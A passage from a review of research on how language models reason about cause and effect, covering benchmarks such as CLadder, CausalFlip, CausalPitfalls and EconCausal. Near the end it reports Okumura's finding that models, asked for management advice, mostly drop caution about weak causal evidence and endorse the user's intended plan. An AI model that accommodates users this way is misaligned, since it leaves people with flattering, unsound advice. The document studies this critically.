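The argument applies even less well to a model that reasons at length. Roy and Parbhoo consider written reasoning, but they assume that right and wrong chains of reasoning differ only at the end. A model that follows the PC algorithm writes down each link it removes and each arrow it draws. Its final answer can then depend on that short list instead of a few words in a long description. The theorem also doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that taught DeepSeek-R1 to reason.

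The scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 show that reasoning models can often solve these problems with up to six variables, but such models may not succeed with 24, where the longer calculation leaves many more chances for error.

Markov equivalence, by contrast, limits every method that uses only correlations and independencies. The graphs A → B → C and A ← B → C are Markov equivalent because both link the same pairs of variables and neither has a collider. Roy and Parbhoo use these graphs to illustrate their theorem but mistakenly say they are not equivalent. Corr2Cause would describe both graphs in the same words, so reasoning from that description could not determine which one was true.

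*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) gives a more careful version of this limit, which applies to any method that receives only the observations but not to a language model that has read about experiments that distinguish the two graphs. So passive text can settle a causal direction if it contains more than correlations.

### Asking a model to imagine experiments

Roy and Parbhoo propose a way around their theorem. A language model generates several candidate graphs, and a separate program looks for a question whose answer differs between them, such as whether C would change if someone set A to a new value. The program asks the model this question and raises the probability of the graphs consistent with its answer. It repeats this with new questions for up to 20 rounds.

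The program assumes that each answer has a 90% chance of being right. If two graphs start out equally likely and three answers in a row favour the same one, its probability rises to

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) ≈ 99.9%.

But the answers come from the same model, which still has only the list of correlations, and not from real interventions. If the list fits both graphs and the variables are just letters, the model can only guess, and it may well guess the same way each time. The program would treat each repetition as new evidence and could assign 99.9% probability to an answer that is no better than a coin toss. An agent that runs real experiments doesn't have this problem, because its answers come from the system it is studying.

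Roy and Parbhoo prove that the method finds the right graph quickly if the model's answers are right more than half of the time. We can't assume that level of accuracy when the correlations leave the direction open. The formula for the number of rounds needed is also too optimistic. With eight candidate graphs and a 10% error rate, it gives one round as sufficient, but a single yes-or-no answer cannot pick one graph out of eight.

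In the reported results, the method nonetheless raised F1 scores on Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2 for the reasoning model GLM-5.1 and from 26.8 to 72.6 for the much older LLaMA-7B. The improvement may come from replacing one hard question with many easy ones and using a program to keep track of the answers, much as the four-prompt method does. It can't come from telling equivalent graphs apart, since Corr2Cause never requires that.

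The starting scores also look too low. GLM-5.1 scored about half of what o3-mini scored with a single prompt that outlined the algorithm, so a better prompt might have produced much of the gain. Roy and Parbhoo report using 7,524 test items, while Jin and colleagues' test set has 1,162, so the scores may not be strictly comparable.

Roy and Parbhoo created 18,000 new items with larger graphs of 7 to 24 variables. A fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 69.7% on the smallest graphs to 35.1% on the largest, while GLM-5.1 with the new method fell only from 91.4% to 79.8%. However, the right answer to all 18,000 items was no, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The results suggest that the method helps a model avoid recommending useless actions, but they don't show that the model can find a useful one in a large system.

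### When the question supplies the graph

CLadder, a widely used test from 2023, gives the model a causal graph and asks it to work out what follows. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item combines a graph of yes-or-no variables with a question from one of Pearl's three levels of causation. A program calculates the answer, and a template turns everything into English.

Here is an invented item of this kind. Motivation affects whether pupils get coaching and whether they pass an exam, and coaching also affects whether they pass. Half of the pupils are motivated. Of these, 80% get coaching, compared with 20% of the others. The pass rates are:

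| | Coached | Not coached |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated pupils | 60% | 70% |
| Other pupils | 20% | 30% |
| All pupils | 52% | 38% |

Does coaching raise the chance of passing? The bottom row suggests that it does, as would a general expectation that actions have positive effects. But motivation is a confounder, so we need the adjustment formula from the first section:

- if every pupil gets coaching: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%
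- if no pupil gets coaching: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

Coaching therefore lowers the pass rate by 10 points, so the right answer is no. The correct calculation depends on the graph. If motivation did not affect who got coaching or who passed, the bottom row would be enough and the answer would be yes.

In the most recent large check of CLadder, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new items. Current reasoning models regularly got over 90% right, while the earliest models scored only slightly above chance. Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a model should need:

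- Without the graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.
- With some or all of the probabilities missing, so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models were still 11 to 21 points above chance.

Small changes to the wording sometimes mattered far more. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right only 8% of the time.

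CLadder's questions contain shortcuts. For questions about the average effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer. A simple statistical classifier that used only superficial features of the text got 87% right. So a high score on CLadder doesn't show that a model would avoid being misled by the bottom row of the coaching table.

Clarke and colleagues think the models probably saw CLadder items in training and learned these patterns. As evidence, they fine-tuned four models that had probably not seen the items, and accuracy rose from between 52% and 64% to over 94% after 16,000 examples. Removing the graph may have had so little effect for a different reason, since a model can often guess the graph from the variables' names. But that wouldn't explain how models did so well without the probabilities.

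Leading models also scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, where guessing gets 50%. This fits the idea that their skill on CLadder doesn't transfer. The result is strange, though, because these models can do much harder mathematics. They may have interpreted the questions differently from the people who wrote them.

Even a perfect score on a better version of CLadder wouldn't show that a model can work out causal direction, because the test supplies it. Working it out is an important part of giving advice, since a user who asks whether to cancel inspections usually doesn't know the direction.

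*NoisyCausal* (Xu and Fu, 2026) tested the effect of unreliable information in the question. GPT-4 answered 62.8% of the unaltered questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 54.0% when the researchers added hidden common causes, and to 50.1% when they swapped the values of a cause and its effect. Such a swap could make it look as if recovery led people to take medicine.

Having GPT-4 draw a causal graph first raised its accuracy on the undisturbed questions to 80.7%. When given a randomly rewired graph instead, it scored 60.9%, below the 65.3% it scored with no graph. Newer models would probably score higher, but the comparison suggests that a wrong graph can make a model less accurate than having no graph.

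### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tries to prevent models from succeeding by matching words. It uses pairs of questions that mention the same events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the second is whether the monsoon season causes an increase in both (yes).

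One question from each pair was in the training data and the other was in the test. A model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would get every test question wrong. The data also included pairs with the opposite pattern of answers, so a model couldn't learn to always answer yes to one form of question.

They tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures.

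| Training | Common cause | Causal chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on CausalFlip | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning, then answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually removed from training | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on answers alone hardly helped, but training on reasoning helped a great deal. For the model in the last row, the researchers gradually stopped training it to reproduce the reasoning steps, starting with the earliest, while continuing to train on the answers. This made it less sensitive to distractions. When they inserted irrelevant text before the reasoning in the training examples, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.2 points, compared with 16.1 for the model trained on full reasoning throughout.

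It is less clear that the model had learned to infer causes. The training examples used stock explanations, such as the absence of a causal path from X to Y or the fact that adjusting for Z removes the correlation. Applying these to umbrella sales and traffic jams requires prior knowledge that one doesn't cause the other. CausalFlip doesn't provide correlations from which the model could infer this.

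CausalFlip is useful for detecting one kind of bad advice, the kind based on false causation. For example, a model that fails the monsoon question might recommend selling fewer umbrellas to reduce traffic. But the test has no questions about whether an effect causes its own cause, so a model could do well on it and still get causal direction wrong.

### Correct answers that tests miss

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used a probe, a simple tool for reading information from a model's internal activity, on Qwen-14B. The probe identified causal directions that the model failed to express in its yes-or-no answers. A low score on a yes-or-no test may therefore reflect trouble expressing the causal direction, though a user who sees only the answer will still get bad advice.

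Tests that ask for a formula have a different problem, because the same quantity can be written in many ways. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a program called DoVerifier to check whether two formulas are equivalent. It uses the ordinary rules of probability and Pearl's do-calculus, which has three rules:

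- ignore an observation if it provides no further information about the outcome
- treat an action as an observation if the two would give the same prediction
- ignore an action if it doesn't affect the outcome

Each rule applies only if the causal graph implies a particular independence. DoVerifier starts from the model's formula and tries every permitted change until it reaches the reference answer or has no changes left to try.

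He and colleagues asked four small models for formulas that answered CLadder questions, then graded them in three ways.

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

Exact matching marked more than a third of Mistral's answers wrong even though they were correct. Using GPT-4o as the judge did not reliably fix this, since it gave two of the models lower scores than exact matching did.

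The researchers also used the program to point out possible mistakes and asked the models to try again, without showing them the reference answer. Accuracy rose for all four models, with Llama 3.1 8B going from 73% to 93%. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

A formula that passes the check is only as good as the causal graph behind it. In the firm's true graph, inspections don't affect incidents, so the third rule gives

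P(incidents | do(inspections)) = P(incidents),

and cancelling inspections achieves nothing. If a model reverses the arrow, the second rule gives

P(incidents | do(inspections)) = P(incidents | inspections),

which implies that cancelling 10 inspections would prevent 4 incidents. When DoVerifier uses the model's own graph, it will accept this derivation too, because every step is valid and the only mistake is the causal direction.

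## Predicting whether an action raises or lowers an outcome

To decide whether to offer coaching, a school needs to know both that coaching affects exam results and the effect sign, which is whether coaching raises or lowers the pass rate. In the coaching example, the simplest comparison gave the wrong sign because coached pupils passed more often, even though coaching lowered their chances.

### Simpson's paradox

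The coaching example is a case of Simpson's paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021), this occurs when an association between two variables appears, disappears or reverses once someone divides the population into groups. Here is an invented case in which a helpful drug looks harmful:

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) |
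| Severe cases | 32 of 80 recovered (40%) | 6 of 20 recovered (30%) |
| All patients | 50 of 100 recovered (50%) | 70 of 100 recovered (70%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 points in both groups. Yet the overall recovery rate is 20 points lower among treated patients than untreated ones, because doctors gave the drug mostly to severely ill patients, who are less likely to recover with or without it. Half of the patients are mild cases, so the adjustment formula from the first section gives a recovery rate of 65% if everyone gets the drug and 55% if nobody does.

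Such a reversal requires the grouping variable to correlate with both the treatment and the outcome. If the doctors had tossed a coin for each patient, about as many mild cases as severe ones would have received the drug, and the bottom row would have shown the benefit. Reversals occur at most about 3% of the time in simulations that fill in tables at random, but doctors do not choose treatments at random.

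The total is sometimes more trustworthy than the groups. Suppose the same numbers came from a trial that assigned the drug by coin toss, and the first row showed patients whose blood pressure was normal a week later, while the second showed those whose blood pressure was high. 80% of treated patients end up with high blood pressure, compared with 20% of untreated ones, so the drug itself moves patients into the group that recovers less often. The total in the bottom row is therefore the right one to use, and it shows that the drug lowers the recovery rate by 20 points.

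The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about birth control pills. The pills can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. To find the pill's overall effect on clots, an analyst should not control for whether women became pregnant.

The two versions have identical numbers, so no calculation on the table can tell them apart. Whether the drug helps or harms depends on the causal direction between treatment and the third variable. The drug helps if severity leads to treatment, and it harms if treatment leads to high blood pressure. A model that reverses this direction will get the sign of the effect wrong even if it correctly identifies that the drug affects recovery.

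### Worlds in which the correlation points the wrong way

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether a language model that has learned from many experiments relies less on correlations. Xun trained small models, with about 25 million parameters each, on artificial worlds. Each world is a set of equations linking at least five numerical variables.

In the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder raises X and lowers Y so strongly that X and Y correlate negatively, even though raising X raises Y. In one such world the correlation was −0.86, while setting X one unit higher raised Y by about 0.53. (Xun calls the sign of this effect its "causal direction", but X is always the cause.)

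The models received only symbols and numbers. Each prompt listed a few records from a world, and the model had to predict what Y would be if somebody set X to a certain value. An observational record gave the values of all the variables, and an experimental record gave their values after somebody had set X.

Xun measured the sign of the effect that a model had inferred by asking it for Y at five settings of X, from −1 to 1, and fitting a straight line to its answers. A slope above 0.05 counted as the right sign, a slope below −0.05 as reversed, and anything between as flat.

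| Records in the prompt | Right sign | Flat | Reversed | Average slope, as a share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
| Experimental only | 41 | 5 | 4 | +0.42 |

Each row describes a different model, trained on the kind of prompt it was tested with. The 29 reversals in the first row are unsurprising, since observational records do not determine the sign of an effect when there is a hidden confounder. The second row is more informative because those prompts included experimental evidence, and the model still reversed the sign in 19 worlds.

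Some reversals happen by chance because each experimental record is a single noisy reading. Xun simulated an ideal reader that fits the best straight line to four such records, and it got the sign wrong 26% of the time. Averaging its predictions over eight fresh sets of records reduced this to 9%, or between four and five worlds out of 50. All the results in the table use this averaging, so the four reversals with experimental records alone are about what noise alone would produce, while the counts of 19 and 29 are far higher.

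Training on more experiments did not help a model that saw only observational records in its prompt. Xun varied the share of experiments in the training data from 0% to 100%, and the model's accuracy in predicting the sign of the effect stayed between 20% and 50% with no upward trend. The average size of the slope more than doubled, from 0.17 to 0.38, but the slope remained negative. The model learned from the experiments that X has a substantial effect but still took the sign from the correlation.

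### Deleting the misleading records

Xun then deleted the observational records from the prompts of the model trained on both kinds of record, without retraining it. This restored the right sign in seven of nine worlds and raised the average slope to 56% of the true one. So the model could use experimental evidence, but the observational records had stopped it from doing so.

Doubling the number of experimental records from two to four had a much smaller effect. The model got the sign right in four of eight worlds and reversed it in two. These tests are very small. A comparison on all 50 worlds found no benefit from doubling, with 18 right, 13 flat and 19 reversed with either number of records. The average slope also matched to three decimal places, which is odd for different prompts, so the comparison may not have worked as intended.

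A larger follow-up gives better evidence. Xun kept four experimental records in every prompt and varied the number of observational ones. For 37 worlds, the model gave readable answers in all three conditions:

| Observational records | Right sign | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Two | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| Four | 17 | 9 | 11 |

With two observational records, the model got most of the signs right, but in about a third of the worlds it stopped responding to X. With four, it often gave the sign of the correlation. Prompt length was not the main cause of these errors. In a similar test on 33 worlds, the model made nine reversals with four real observational records, but only one when the numbers in those records were replaced with zeros.

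Xun suggests that the model learned to follow correlations because doing so usually gave the right answer in training. Most training questions concerned pairs of variables without a hidden confounder, and for those pairs the correlation has the same sign as the causal effect. A model that follows correlations will fail where a confounder reverses the sign.

### A learned preference for positive effects

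Raising X raised Y in all the training worlds and all 50 test worlds, so a model that always predicted an increase, regardless of the evidence, would have got every sign right. The 41 successes with experimental records therefore do not prove that the model used those records.

To check, Xun converted problems from CLadder into the same format. In 27 of the 50 problems with a confounder, the action lowers the outcome. The model trained on experimental records predicted an increase in 24 of those 27, and the model trained on both kinds of records did so in 25.

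Xun then retrained the models on worlds where the effect was equally likely to be positive or negative. On worlds like those in training, the model with only experimental records produced slopes averaging 74% of the true ones, so it had learned to infer the effect's sign from the evidence. The predictions of the model with both kinds of record stayed flat. On the CLadder problems, the preference for positive effects was about as strong as before.

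A model with a similar bias would give poor advice. People usually ask about an action because they hope it will work, and the model would tend to predict that it will.

### What such small models can show

Xun repeated the main comparison with a 930-million-parameter model. Given both kinds of record, the model reversed the sign in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave readable answers, or 32%. Given experimental records alone, it did so in three of 50, or 6%.

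This suggests that the problem does not disappear in larger models, but the larger model had also learned the task less well. Even with experimental records alone, its predictions were flat in 33 of 50 worlds, and its average slope was only 7% of the true slope. It also reversed the direction of the effect in a largely different set of worlds than the smaller model did. So the experiment does not show whether the problem grows or shrinks as models get larger.

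The results are weak evidence about the models people use. Xun's small models were trained without words, on a single family of artificial worlds, and they answered immediately. Llama 3.3 70B, which is far from the largest model in use, has 2,800 times as many parameters. Its training text also included explanations of why randomised trials are more trustworthy than correlations, and it can write out its reasoning before answering.

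The experiments show that a model that can use experimental evidence can still fail to use it when observational evidence is also present. It is not known whether deployed models do this with pasted-in data, although reversed correlations can also mislead agents built on much larger models. A user with both trial results and ordinary records can easily check by asking the question again with the trial results alone and seeing whether the answer changes.

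### Giving models raw data

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave ten deployed language models simulated data sets that each contained a statistical trap. Their test, CausalPitfalls, has 75 questions and 75 data sets of more than 500 rows. It covers six kinds of problem:

- misleading correlations, including Simpson's paradox and selection on a collider
- distinguishing experiments from observation, and estimating effects
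- what would have happened otherwise
- effects that run through other variables
- working out causal directions from data
- whether a finding holds for other populations, places or times

In one of the Simpson's paradox data sets, a drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. The easiest version of the question names age as the confounder and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. The hardest version asks only whether the drug affects recovery.

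GPT-4o marked the answers using a detailed scheme. For Simpson's paradox, full marks required noticing the confounder, describing the effect within each group, and explaining that the overall figures mislead. An answer based only on the overall figures got no marks. Three doctoral students in statistics also marked 150 answers, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

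The models answered either directly from the raw data or after writing code to analyse it. The table shows the percentage of available marks that six of them earned.

| Model | All problems, no code | All problems, with code | Misleading correlations, no code | Misleading correlations, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 17.3 | 47.1 |
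| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 25.9 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 4.7 |

Averaged over all ten models, code raised scores by about 8 points on problems about misleading correlations, where a model has to split several hundred rows into groups and compare rates, which is tedious to do by reading but takes only a few lines of code. The largest average gain, about 14 points, was on whether a finding holds for other populations, places or times. Across all problems, the average rose only from 23.2 to 25.2 because scores fell on three other kinds of problem. The weakest models often wrote code that failed, but with one chance to fix it, they scored about the same as they did without code. On problems about working out causal directions, code lowered o4-mini's score from 37.0 to 26.7.

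Hints raised scores substantially. Without code, o4-mini earned 60.7% of the marks on the easiest questions and 17.8% on the hardest. With code, it earned 56.7% and 32.8%. Questions from people seeking advice usually resemble the hardest ones, because someone who could name the confounder would already know what to adjust for.

These percentages are marks for a full analysis, so they do not measure how often a model got the sign of the effect wrong. A short answer with the right sign could earn few marks, and the harder questions ask for less detail, which may explain part of the drop. All ten models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

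Newer models write code that runs much more reliably, but *CausalVerify* (2026) found that neither working code nor the right study design ensured a correct estimate. It tested models on settings from 259 real papers and 100 simulated scenarios, and scored whether the code ran separately from whether the estimate was correct.

The invented drug table shows how this can happen. A program that compares all treated patients with all untreated ones will run without errors, but its estimate will have the wrong sign. It will show the drug lowering the recovery rate by 20 points, a statistically significant difference with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 33 points.

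### When the name outweighs the data

Du and colleagues also describe a case in which models' answers depended more on a product's name than on the data about it. They simulated data on a drink and people's health, with the drink beneficial in one version and harmful in the other. They called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and asked three models about each of the four combinations of name and effect.

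GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, regardless of the data they received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the drink was beneficial in all four cases. Each model was right in two of the four cases, no better than chance. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Replacing the name with a neutral one, such as "drink A", would remove this influence. But a model also uses names to identify likely confounders, such as inferring that people who buy health drinks probably exercise more. It may be best to ask the question once with the real name and once with the neutral one, and to investigate any difference between the answers.

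Models can also diagnose Simpson's paradox where it doesn't occur. Du and colleagues gave them real data on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether it showed a bias in favour of men. Every model they tested got this wrong, either inferring bias from the raw success rates or invoking Simpson's paradox. A proper analysis found no evidence of bias within any discipline, and women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive ones. Models need to check whether there is a reliable difference to explain before they use Simpson's paradox to explain it.

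### Findings that do not carry over

Many people who want advice have no data. A city considering a higher minimum wage may know only that some other place tried it. The policy can raise employment in one place and lower it in another, depending on factors such as enforcement and the state of the labour market.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict how a cause affects an outcome. The October 2026 version of its collection contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a short description of the setting, and one of four results: an increase, a decrease, no statistically significant effect, or mixed effects.

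GPT-5 mini extracted the findings, and other models filtered them. Three economists checked 206 findings from before the last filter and judged the causal direction at least mostly correct in 99.5% of them. This agrees with Antonucci and colleagues' result that models rarely reverse a causal direction stated in a text. Predicting the sign of an effect in a new setting was much harder.

In the main test, 19 models received a finding from one study and had to predict the result of another study on the same or a comparable question. For example, a field experiment in China found that higher subsidies led more people to take out insurance, and the model had to predict the effect of subsidies on an American insurance exchange. Mean accuracy was 74.75%, not much better than the 70.1% that copying the first study's result would have achieved.

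The two studies had different results in 124 of the 415 pairs, and the models averaged only 44.27% on those pairs. In 50 of them, one study found an increase and the other a decrease. The rest involve a mixed result or no significant effect.

To test what the supplied finding contributed, Lee and colleagues also asked the questions without it and with an unrelated finding in its place.

| Results of the two studies | No finding supplied | Unrelated finding | Related finding |
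|---|---|---|---|
| Same (291 pairs) | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| Different (124 pairs) | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

Giving the models a related finding raised their accuracy by 4.4 points when its result matched the one they had to predict and lowered it by 11.5 points when it did not. The drop was 17.3 points when the two studies found effects of opposite sign. Overall, the models were slightly more accurate without a related finding, at 75.1%.

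These figures also indicate when a precedent is worth supplying. If a share m of precedents have a different result, the average change in accuracy is

4.4 × (1 − m) − 11.5 × m points.

This is positive only if m is below about 28%. A precedent from elsewhere therefore improves the average prediction only if it has more than about a 72% chance of having the same result. The user has no easy way of knowing whether it does.

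The averages hide large differences between models. The last column of this table shows accuracy when the researchers gave the models the wrong result for the first study without telling them it was wrong.

| Model | All pairs | Pairs with different results | First result falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
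| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 39.5% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% | 13.7% | 28.9% |
| Mean of 19 models | 74.8% | 44.3% | 58.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly the best, but it may have memorized some of the studies. Given only the setting, cause and outcome, it could name the title, an author and the journal for 78% of a sample of 68 papers. However, its answers were no more accurate for the papers it could identify. It still scored 82.2% on another 101 pairs, where the paper to be predicted came out after August 2025. That set differs in other ways, so the 8-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of memorization.

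In tests on 100 questions, raising reasoning effort from minimal to low made GPT-5 models more accurate on pairs with different results and on falsified questions. Beyond that, more reasoning lowered accuracy on the falsified questions by an average of 9.7 points across the models compared, because the models agreed with the false result more often.

### Predicting an effect where there is none

The models were especially bad at predicting that an action would have no significant effect, so if they were used to give advice, they would recommend many actions that achieve nothing. Averaged over all the tests, they correctly predicted 77.6% of the increases, 64.0% of the decreases, and only 19.16% of the cases where the study reported no significant effect.

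The models may still have been right in some of the other 81% of those cases, because a study that finds no significant effect can miss a real one if the effect is small or the data are noisy. Journals also publish few such findings, which may have made the models more likely to predict an effect.

GPT-4o also rarely answered "unknown" when Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and allowed that answer. It did so for only 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance questions, even though the effect of a minimum wage, for instance, can depend on the details they removed.

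Economists do not find these questions easy either. Three economists answered ten questions from each test, and the table compares their results with those of the 12 commercial models on the same questions.

| Test | Economists | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, no finding supplied | 35.6% | 55.8% |
| Finance, no finding supplied | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Related finding supplied | 70.0% | 68.9% |
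| Related finding with a different result | 47.2% | 36.3% |
| Falsified finding | 23.3% | 50.3% |

The economists did better than the models when a genuine finding did not carry over, but much worse when the finding was false. Each test had about 30 answers, and some rows had fewer, so these differences are only suggestive. The questions also covered many fields, while an economist advising a government would normally work within one and could look up the evidence.

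### Leaning towards one side of a debate

The direction of some economic effects is politically contested. Supporters of free markets tend to expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of government intervention tend to expect it to sustain employment. A model that has learned one side's expectations could make predictable errors about the sign of an effect.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, looked for this in the same collection of findings. They had four language models state which result the interventionist and free-market sides would each expect. The two sides' expectations differed on 1,056 findings. The actual result matched one side's expectation in 878 of these, the interventionist side's in 507 and the free-market side's in 371.

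They then asked 20 models to predict the results. Seventeen were more accurate when the interventionist side was right. Commercial models averaged 72.5% in those cases and 64.1% when the free-market side was right, while models with freely downloadable weights averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. The gap was largest for health care, at 20.2 points, and almost absent for trade, at 1.0 point.

The three exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were slightly more accurate when the free-market side was right. Opus 4.6 had the largest difference of the three, at 3.3 points. Newer models generally leaned less towards intervention than older ones.

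The gap in accuracy probably exaggerates the bias. The interventionist side was right in 57.7% of the cases. Someone who knew only this, and guessed "interventionist" 57.7% of the time, would be right in 57.7% of the cases where that side was right and 42.3% of the others. That guesser would show a gap of 15.4 points despite picking the interventionist side no more often than it was right. When the models chose one side's expected result, they chose the interventionist one 59.5% of the time, less than two points above the true share.

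The models' mistakes are a better guide to whether they lean towards intervention, because the guesser would err equally often in each direction. Mistakes that favoured intervention outnumbered those that favoured markets by 2.3% of all mistakes for commercial models and 7.3% for downloadable ones. So the models do seem to lean towards intervention, but the lean is small on average and much smaller than their overall error rate on these questions.

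The source of the lean is uncertain. Two Qwen models already showed the accuracy gap before developers trained them to follow instructions, which suggests that it comes from the original training text. The later training made them more accurate but widened the gap, from 9.9 to 20.3 points in the smaller model. Lee and colleagues add that the published findings may be a skewed sample, since researchers and journals choose which questions to study and which results to print. They also found that adding a finding that favoured one side to the prompt did not reliably correct the models' predictions.

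## How a request for advice changes what models say about cause

Most of the tests so far asked models directly about cause and effect, but people who want advice seldom do. A manager might ask how to introduce a new tool without asking whether the evidence for it is confounded, and a model can answer fluently without mentioning causation.

Causal caution means saying that the evidence does not establish causation, explaining why, and proposing a check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) compared how often models show this caution when answering an academic question and when answering a manager.

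### An academic request and a management request

Okumura wrote six scenarios in Japanese about organisations that changed after adopting AI, for example by writing reports faster or cutting staff. In each one, the evidence was too weak to show that the AI was responsible. Each scenario had an academic and a management version. The academic version described the finding, told the model to examine it "from the perspective of causal relationships", and asked whether it showed that AI had caused the change. The management version asked for help with a decision on the same subject.

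Four models answered each version ten times, which gave 480 answers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the first half of 2026.

Claude Opus 4.7 then scored every answer from 0 to 3. The table illustrates the scale with invented answers to one scenario, in which a project-management department adopted AI agents, held fewer routine meetings and completed more of its tasks. The scenario's built-in flaw is that the department may have adopted the agents to cut meetings.

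| Score | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treats the correlation as causal | AI agents cut meetings, so adopt them |
| 1 | Adds only a vague reservation | Results may vary, so consider this carefully |
| 2 | Names a specific alternative explanation | The department may have bought the agents because it already wanted fewer meetings |
| 3 | Explains what evidence would settle the matter | Give the agents to half of your teams, chosen at random, and compare |

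Okumura counted a score of 2 or 3 as causal caution.

Okumura labels the flaw in this scenario reverse causation, but two causal graphs fit the description. In the first, a drive to cut meetings led the department both to buy the agents and to cancel meetings. The drive is then a confounder, and crediting the agents with the drop in meetings is false causation. In the second, having fewer meetings led to the purchase, perhaps because managers needed another way to follow the work. Only the second is reverse causation. In both graphs, a company that buys the agents and changes nothing else will hold as many meetings as before.

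The table shows the share of answers with causal caution. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura collected new answers to the management requests and then asked each model to reconsider.

| Model | Academic request | Management request | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% |
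| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Only 35 of the 240 management answers in the first experiment showed caution, and 34 of those came from a single scenario. In that scenario, the manager mentions that a consulting firm's reports took 40% less time after it adopted AI, and asks how to judge whether to do the same. The requests in the other five scenarios presuppose a course of action, such as presenting the benefits of AI to a board, and only 1 of the 200 answers to them showed caution.

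### The managers left out the evidence

This comparison is less reliable for the meetings scenario, because the request for advice left out the statistics. Okumura's description of the method says that both versions presented the same statistics, but the full prompts, in an appendix, show that only the consulting-firm scenario did so. In the request, the manager writes that the company would like to adopt AI agents to become more efficient, and asks where to start. It mentions no department and no fall in meetings, so it contains no correlation for the model to be cautious about. Okumura deliberately left the figures out, treating them as shared background, but each answer came from a new session that did not include them.

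That leaves one scenario in which the academic and management requests are comparable. The two Claude models and GPT-5.5 were cautious in all ten management answers, as they were in the academic ones. Gemini was cautious in four of its ten management answers. This scenario also had the most open question, so it is unclear whether the models were careful because the request stated the correlation or because the manager had not yet decided. A better experiment would state the correlation in every management request and vary only whether the manager has already chosen what to do.

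The 1 in 200 figure still matters because managers do ask where to start without giving any evidence, and the models' responses almost never raised the question of whether the tool works. But the figure does not show that a request for advice makes a model overlook flaws in evidence included in the prompt.

Okumura suggests that training on human feedback rewards helpful answers, and that a request for a plan therefore suppresses caution the model could have expressed. The second experiment supports the claim that the model was capable of such caution. After a one-sentence follow-up, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships," the number of cautious answers rose from 33 to 219 out of 240, even though the follow-up named no confounder or other flaw.

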